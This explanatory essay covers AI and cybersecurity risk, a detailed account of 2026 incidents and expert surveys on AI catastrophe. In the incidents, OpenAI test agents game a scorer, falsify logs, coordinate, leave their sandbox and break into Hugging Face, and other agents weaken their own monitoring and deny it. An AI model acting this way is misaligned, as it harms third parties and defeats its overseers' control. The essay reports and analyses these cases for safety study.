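A company can use AI to find flaws in its software before an attacker does. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A year later, the effect was visible outside contests. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

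Some developers try to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to organizations that maintain important software. The head start lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, and the NCSC's description of cheap open models suggests that this may not take long.

Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until the software's users install the repair. Phones often install repairs overnight, while a water company may run the same control computers for 20 years and be reluctant to change them. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital that lets an agent change its computer settings may break something that patients depend on, whereas a criminal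 has little to lose if an agent breaks something.

AI might still favour defenders in the long run, since they can use it to search their software for flaws before selling it, but the next few years look riskier. The NCSC expects AI-powered malware to hit British infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen so far, and that none of the weaknesses involved are new. This is encouraging, but it applies only to attacks the agency has seen. Present tools are easy to detect because they make a lot of noise on a network, and the agency warns that later ones may be quieter. Its advice became more urgent on December 1, after two models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute has built, even though nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. KBY Technologies'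 *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes a post in which the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

### How bad could a cyberattack be?

NotPetya was probably the most expensive cyberattack so far. Russian military hackers released it in Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread around the world by itself within hours, making the data on infected computers unusable. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), in Wired, gives a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage, about as much as the world economy produced in an hour at the time.

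One of the victims was Maersk, which had close to a fifth of the world's shipping capacity and lost nearly all its computers. Its staff found the only surviving copy of a crucial database in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect the machine before the attack. Besides this luck, Maersk had paper, telephones and people who knew how to improvise, and it rebuilt its network of 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in about ten days.

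A long power outage would be far worse. Water pumps, fuel stations, refrigerators and payment systems all need electricity, and a large city has only a few days' food in its shops. If a whole country lost power for months, a great many people could die. In 2008 the chairman of a US commission on electromagnetic attacks told Congress that it was realistic to expect about 90 percent of Americans to die within a year of losing their infrastructure. The figure came from a novel and concerned a weapon that physically destroys electronics, so it is probably much too high for a cyberattack. But even if 90 percent of people in every country died, about 800 million would survive.

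Survivors would have a good chance of rebuilding, because a cyberattack leaves most machinery intact. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, workers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. Around 700 million people already live without electricity and so would not lose power, although many of them rely on imported food or fertilizer. Power companies use different equipment from one another, some of it too old to be connected to a network, so no single flaw would let an attacker into all of it.

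Physical damage could make recovery much slower. In a 2007 test in Idaho, American researchers destroyed a large generator using only computer commands. A big transformer can take more than a year to replace, and the factories that make transformers need electricity too. Recovery could take a few terrible years instead of a month, but the survivors would still have tools, books and engineers.

Repeated attacks would be harder to recover from. Suppose repair crews restore 10 percent of the broken equipment each day. If attackers disable 1 percent of the working equipment each day, about 9 percent of all equipment will be out of service at any time. If AI agents let them disable 10 percent a day, half will be out of service. But operators could respond by cutting the connections the attackers use and running what they can by hand. A human attacker would also have to want the collapse to continue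 while their own country's food ran out.

Even with AI, a cyberattack therefore seems very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by itself, but it could contribute to one indirectly.

### Indirect routes

The first concerns nuclear weapons. An intruder could cause a crisis deliberately, by feeding false data to a warning system or shutting it down, or by accident. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), the nuclear policy scholar James Acton points out that some satellites and communications networks serve both nuclear and ordinary forces. A country that finds an intruder in such a network cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying, preparing for a conventional war or trying to prevent nuclear retaliation. AI agents could make an accidental crisis more likely because they explore networks quickly and thoroughly, and might enter a sensitive system their operators never meant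 to touch. Even so, RAND's conclusion that some people would probably survive a nuclear war applies however the war begins.

Stealing a powerful AI model may be a more important route. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring, retrain it to ignore its safeguards and pass it on to others. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways of attacking the systems that hold the weights, and concluded that companies could not yet protect them against the most capable states. Roberts notes that cryptocurrency companies usually have excellent security, but a fake job interview still helped hackers get into Binance. Engineers at AI companies also get many job offers, so hackers could target them the same way.

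Stealing an advanced AI model would begin as misuse but could lead to loss of control. If the model were misaligned, the thief would be running it with fewer precautions than its developer and probably less understanding of it. Theft could also shrink a cautious developer's lead over its rivals, leaving it less time to test its next model. A stolen model is no more capable than the original, but theft would undermine any safety plan that depends on only a few careful companies having the most powerful systems.

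An uncontrolled AI system could also use hacking to get money and computers. After the freezes, the Binance thieves kept at least $3.3 billion. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, that would be enough to rent about 125,000 advanced AI chips for a year. A system that could steal on this scale would not need anyone to give it resources, and could pay people to do physical work. It would still have to launder the money, and a cloud company would probably ask questions about such a large customer.

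Hijacked computers would be cheaper but less useful. Malicious software can survive for years without anyone directing it. Conficker, a worm that began spreading in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later, long after its makers had apparently abandoned it. It did little harm in that time because it could not adapt or plan. An AI agent could do both, but the most capable models need specialized chips with fast connections between them and would run very badly on scattered old office computers. To keep running at full strength, an escaped system would need to get into data centres, where the owners could notice its electricity use and cut it off.

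## Incident reports: AI agents that attacked systems without being told to

In July 2026, while trying to cheat on a test, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. No person chose Hugging Face as a target, unlike Binance, which human hackers chose. OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorized attack.

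### The test and the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent software with a particular flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' abilities. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and the test's makers estimate that the specified flaw is useless to an attacker in 30 to 40 percent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks and a lot of time began looking for other ways to get a passing score.

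On July 8, one of these agents found a way to leave messages where others could read them, and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that eventually took part, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available.

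The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. OpenAI wasn't checking how they got their answers, so they could have submitted these and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their methods, so they put most of their effort into fooling that check. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents recruited others, which were almost out of time, to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own results.

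The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents left their test environment, found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and got into the company's own systems on July 11. About 700 agents took part. They ran commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to some systems, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, the company said it had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

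### The missed warnings

OpenAI could have stopped this much earlier. Its agents had been leaving messages for one another since May 12, when one asked for a file missing from its task. Later that month, an internal team saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using the messages. On June 27, a security alarm led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were communicating and probing the internal network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

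A week later, the agents' activity overloaded a shared internal service, and investigators found that agents had given themselves administrator powers over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were exchanging messages again the next day. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

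OpenAI then failed to notice the attack. After Hugging Face announced that an AI system had broken in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered its own role only on July 20, a day after agents broke into parts of its network and set off an alarm. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

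OpenAI believes the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Even if it had, the team might not have stopped them, because people also received the alarm on June 27 and let the test continue.

### Two accounts of the same attack

OpenAI and METR both published reports on August 26 that largely agree on what happened but differ on why. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. Hugging Face had also concluded that the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat", in a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*.

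METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR's explanation seems better than the idea that the agents were trying to steal the answers, since they had little reason to steal what they could already produce. But an AI model classified the agents' goals, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail.

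The two reports also seem to conflict on concealment. OpenAI says it observed attempts to falsify records of agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that OpenAI gave it. These entries were small, obvious trials of a technique, though METR could not rule out subtler ones. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors rely on different logs from the records METR received. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not address the difference.

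Only OpenAI could examine how training had produced this behaviour, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. OpenAI found that cheating of this general kind became more common during training, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents.

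METR's investigation was short, and OpenAI set many of its terms. Three people spent six days at the company's offices. They examined events between July 7 and July 13 and answered seven agreed questions. The agreement did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

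METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse records too long for people to read. It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case the model failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule this out.

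Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* was posted, were grateful for it but objected to these terms. One argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, and wanted investigators to have access like that of the board that investigates American plane crashes. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them much more data for the last visit, and they published findings on motive and concealment that are less favorable to OpenAI than its own account.

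### A cyberattack without an attacker

The Hugging Face incident does not fit the usual division between misuse and superintelligence. It was a cyberattack with no malicious person behind it, and the agents were clearly not superintelligent. They misunderstood how the test would score them, and some crashed their own runs. An expert interviewed by Scientific American thought the agents had not invented a wholly new hacking method, but stood out for combining several flaws and pursuing their objective into a live system.

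The incident was an accident, because neither OpenAI's developers nor the people running the test intended any harm. It was also a case of misalignment. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One of these agents then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

People could shut the agents down once they knew what was happening, so the incident was not a full loss of control. But for several days, the people who could stop the agents did not know they needed to. A more capable system that could stay unnoticed for long enough might not need to resist shutdown.

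### How much of the takeover argument came true?

The incident matches some parts of the argument that AI could take over, but not the parts that would make a takeover last:

| What a takeover would involve | What happened |
|---|---|
| Goals the developers did not intend | Seen: agents tried to fool the scorer |
| Gathering useful resources | Seen: agents collected login details and the use of outside computers |
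| Coordination | Seen: about 1,200 agents communicated, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Concealment | Partly seen: agents tried to deceive automated checks, but rarely people |
| A lasting aim | Not seen: agents wanted to pass a test |
| Survival outside the company | Not seen |
| Ability to resist being stopped | Not seen |

The incident is strong evidence that developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend. It also makes Thorstad's point that language models have read a great deal about what people want less reassuring. Many of these agents recognized that they were doing something wrong, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent did refuse to join the attack because the attack was malicious. Another, which had itself found a way into Hugging Face, vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But METR found only three to six cases in which an agent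 considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

METR's findings also give some support to the theory of instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents in its sample, 66 showed a general interest in getting shared computers or login details, often without a clear idea of how these would help. But the agents did not show the concern for survival that Omohundro expected of his chess robot. Some agreed to end their own runs early so that others could learn from the result, and one wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

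In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to describing agents as giddy with excitement or as having "sacrificed themselves", and prefers the dry style of a crash report. This is a fair objection because nobody knows whether the agents felt anything. Their behavior is still consistent with instrumental convergence, which predicts that a system will preserve itself only when doing so serves its goal. A group of agents can therefore keep a project going even if its members don't try to survive.

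The absence of a lasting aim is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The first agent on the message board passed its notes to a successor with more time left. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Later agents could continue the work, but its purpose was still to do well on a test, and neither report describes a plan for anything afterwards.

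The agents used computers outside OpenAI to relay instructions and store files, but as far as the reports show, they did not copy the models' weights, so OpenAI could still stop them by turning off its own machines. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that a model capable of leaving a test environment could eventually copy its weights and set itself up elsewhere. That would still be a large step, because a frontier model needs many specialized chips and someone to pay for them.

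The agents hardly tried to resist being stopped, so it is hard to judge whether they could have. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents noted that their logins no longer worked and waited. By then the main coordinators were no longer running, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, began rebuilding the affected systems, and had shut down the research models by July 23. However, the agents that broke into OpenAI's network on July 19 had obtained login details for its security-monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report the agents using them, but they would be very useful to a system trying to avoid detection.

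### Cotra's warning and the sceptics

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment, speaking for herself. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. This time, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, looked for general ways to defeat the test, and tried to hide what they had done.

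Cotra fears that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and try to keep it running. She expected frontier agents to be capable of this within about six months, by the end of February 2027, but did not predict a takeover by then. In her scenario, the hidden agents would first recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, until the agents controlled how it developed future AI systems. If governments and armies had also come to depend on those systems, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

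Cotra's "halfway" is a rough impression, and it doesn't mean that a takeover has a 50 percent chance. The second half could be much harder than the first, since it contains everything that would make a takeover permanent. But her argument doesn't depend on the figure. Agents have already broken into an AI company's internal systems, and they made little effort to hide from people because they were trying to fool a scorer. Cotra thinks that they could easily have been stealthier if they had worried about human investigators, and that the next warning may therefore be less obvious.

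Sceptics see the incident as agents chasing a score in a badly secured test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that OpenAI had weakened the safeguards on purpose, so the incident showed the most the models could do rather than how they normally behave. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, says it makes no sense to think a language model could develop malicious intent, and blames OpenAI for carelessness with an unpredictable tool. Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* attributes it to poor governance.

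OpenAI's later experiments partly support them. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its public products, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. If the same reduction had applied to the July attack, there would have been about seven attackers instead of 700, and they might never have found one another. But companies run far more agents in ordinary use than in any one test, so even a much lower rate could produce real attacks.

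The sceptics are right about security and about malice, but the takeover argument requires only goals that conflict with people's interests, not malice. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company when their instructions told them to use only one flaw. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

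### Other incidents in 2026

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

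Two later cases bear more directly on human control. In October, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Even if it was harmless over-persistence, weakening the monitoring makes it harder for people to notice the next problem.

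*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes unintended actions that the company's model Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Some of these actions happened during internal use rather than testing, so a badly secured hacking test cannot fully explain such behaviour.

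METR had warned of something similar in May, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it very hard to remove. It expected this to change substantially within months.

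The events of July fit that assessment fairly well. The agents pursued a project that nobody had approved, and it ran for days before anyone intervened, though people were able to end it once they tried. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strictest sense.

### What companies choose to publish

Incident reports are good evidence that something can happen, but not of how often it does. Suppose one company has 200 incidents in a year, notices 10 percent of them and publishes half of those, so it reports ten. Another has 50 incidents, notices 80 percent and publishes all of those it notices, so it reports 40. The second company looks four times as dangerous, although it had a quarter as many incidents. OpenAI's 19 cases therefore don't show that its agents are worse than those of a company that has published none.

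Companies also have reasons not to disclose such incidents. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* credits OpenAI for reporting the attack, but says it may have confessed because the police were already investigating. If so, similar incidents that no outsider noticed might never have become public. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack itself secret.

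Outside evaluators depend on the companies' cooperation too. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information, and let companies remove details about themselves. METR admits it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies could not veto the report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR also considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, though it stands by its conclusions.

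A law could require companies to report serious incidents and let investigators choose their own questions, but it would not reveal incidents the companies had missed. Agents that hide badly are more likely to get caught, so published cases will tend to make agents look worse at hiding than they are. The lack of any known case in which agents deceived their developers for months is therefore only mildly reassuring.

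## Surveys and forecasts: what experts expect

Incident reports cover only what AI systems have already done, so researchers mostly ask experts how likely something far worse is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about both misuse and misalignment, making their survey the most direct comparison of the two dangers so far.

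### The Delphi study

The core team, at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The team held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations take no further precautions specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities for the highest level of harm, which the researchers called "catastrophic":

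| Risk | What it includes | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI systems that can deceive, design weapons, hack or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or a malfunction | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | people using AI to build or use weapons, including malware | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
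| Misalignment | AI systems acting against human goals or values | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are in a race | 16.6% | 7% |

The first two figures are too close to rank, since the uncertainty on each is about five percentage points or more in either direction. They also don't separate loss of control from misuse, because the first category includes a good deal of misuse. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both. The misalignment row is closer to loss of control, and its figure is only slightly lower than the one for weapons and cyberattacks.

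"Catastrophic" also included harms far less severe than extinction. An outcome would qualify if it caused more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000), more than $100 billion in losses, or a less tangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. A cyberattack ten times as expensive as NotPetya would be enough, even if nobody died. False information, which few people regard as a route to extinction, had a 12.8 percent chance of reaching this level.

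The scale had no higher level, so a disaster that killed a million people counted the same as one that killed everyone. Two risks could be equally likely to be catastrophic in this sense but differ greatly in how likely they are to end humanity. The study therefore gives a lot of information about which disasters experts expect soon, but almost none about which of them would be existential.

The probabilities may be too high as well. Experts who are worried about AI are probably more likely to answer a long survey about its dangers, and each rated only risks in their own field. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks comes from the 84 who claimed expertise in that subject. When all 272 picked the three risks that concerned them most, weapons and cyberattacks still came first, but only 27 percent chose them. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent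 AI risks, according to 272 experts*: "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

### Estimates of extinction

The largest survey to ask about extinction itself dates from 2023. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, heard from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. Some of these researchers answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

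| What would cause it | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high, as it had also been in 2022. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The likely explanation is that a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category, and people judge what they can imagine to be more probable. The survey had no matching question about extinction through misuse, so it doesn't show which danger researchers thought was greater.

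The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. Still, about two thirds thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and more than half of those asked thought that people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. Researchers' concern did not rise steadily between 2019 and 2023. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome rose from 2 percent in a 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), to 5 percent in 2023, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent in the year to 2023.

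AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting. To deal with this, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022, which Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). It brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They argued with one another for months and could win prizes. These were their median forecasts for AI by the year 2100:

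| Group | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the discussions were supposed to bring the experts and superforecasters closer to agreement, but failed. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left, was about eight times the superforecasters'.

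Most of that gap comes from disagreement about whether there will be a catastrophe at all. Dividing the second column by the first suggests that experts gave a catastrophe of this size roughly a 25 percent chance of ending in extinction, and superforecasters roughly 18 percent. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from medians. Both groups apparently thought that AI could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors, much as RAND concluded for nuclear war.

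Some of the tournament's short-term questions can now be scored. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that all groups of forecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that level by then.

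Across all 38 questions that could be scored, including ones on climate and weapons, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. So although the superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve, they could still be right that very capable AI won't kill everyone.

### A newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, in a project described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the answer depended on how far AI advances by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant by then, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people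 at both mental and physical work.

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. The two groups disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

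The panel's answers also make the Delphi figures look high. Its experts gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happened, they gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together these figures imply about a 15 percent chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21 percent chance by 2030 for weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their financial threshold was similar and their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher.

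Part of the difference may arise because the Delphi study also covered other kinds of harm, and its experts could add up the damage from many smaller events. But people who specialize in a danger may also tend to rate it highly.

### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers by orders of magnitude. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karger's team asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. Most people have no feeling for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, and "5 percent" may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may be smaller, though nobody has shown by how much.

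The time horizon matters because a longer period leaves more time for something to go wrong. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.02 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2030, 1.1 percent by 2050 and 3 percent by 2100. An estimate with no date can't be compared with any of these.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI, using an adapted version of Grace and colleagues' first question. Before anyone had spoken, the median answer was around 50 percent, ten times what AI researchers had said. The audience answered more than two years later and the wording differed slightly, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also not a typical group. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a conference for leaders in the field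 of existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but people who take jobs preventing a disaster have probably already decided that it is a serious possibility.

Choosing respondents from people who publish at machine learning conferences is more neutral, but the sample is still biased, because someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone might well decide not to spend a career improving it.

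### Individual estimates and the sceptics

Journalists often quote a person's p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie list figures of 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, more than 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 20 percent for Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive. They warn that many people don't give a date, and that "doom" can mean anything from extinction to a permanent loss of influence.

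The 46 percent listed for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that the 10 to 25 percent often quoted for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could include disasters from which people would recover.

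Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but in the same CNN interview in August 2026 he called such estimates a "gut feeling", Axios reports. Someone can feel that a danger is serious and still know that the number attached to it means very little. Because these estimates are gut feelings, nobody should treat the difference between his figure and Bengio's as a scientific disagreement.

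Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also considers any figure a wild guess, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. The theory of instrumental convergence doesn't assume any such desire, so the first argument doesn't refute it. The second argument is stronger, because early jet engines were unreliable and nobody could have proved in advance that they would become safe. But people might not get the same chance to learn from failures with a system that could resist correction.

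Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the cybersecurity researcher who calls the doomsday arguments science fiction, told the Associated Press, in the article on ABC News, that they are tempting for AI companies because they help to recruit "certain types of folks". A company can surely benefit from describing its product as the most powerful invention in history, which is a good reason to discount what companies say. This motive explains less about what everyone else says, since only about 4 percent of the Delphi experts who named their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company. A claim can also be true even if the person making it has a motive to do so.

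### Statements, letters and a resignation

In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement discredited the idea that only cranks worried about extinction. But its single sentence gave no probability or mechanism, so people could sign it for quite different reasons, such as fear of AI-designed pandemics or fear of rogue machines.

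In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. The signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The request was fairly modest, since someone who thinks a disaster unlikely might still want these tools to exist.

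Jacob Coxon went further in early September. After three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he left the industry, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he didn't call it fake. He also argued that researchers carry on because they expect a rival to be less careful, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

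Coxon's resignation was unusual because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another team leader at the company, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

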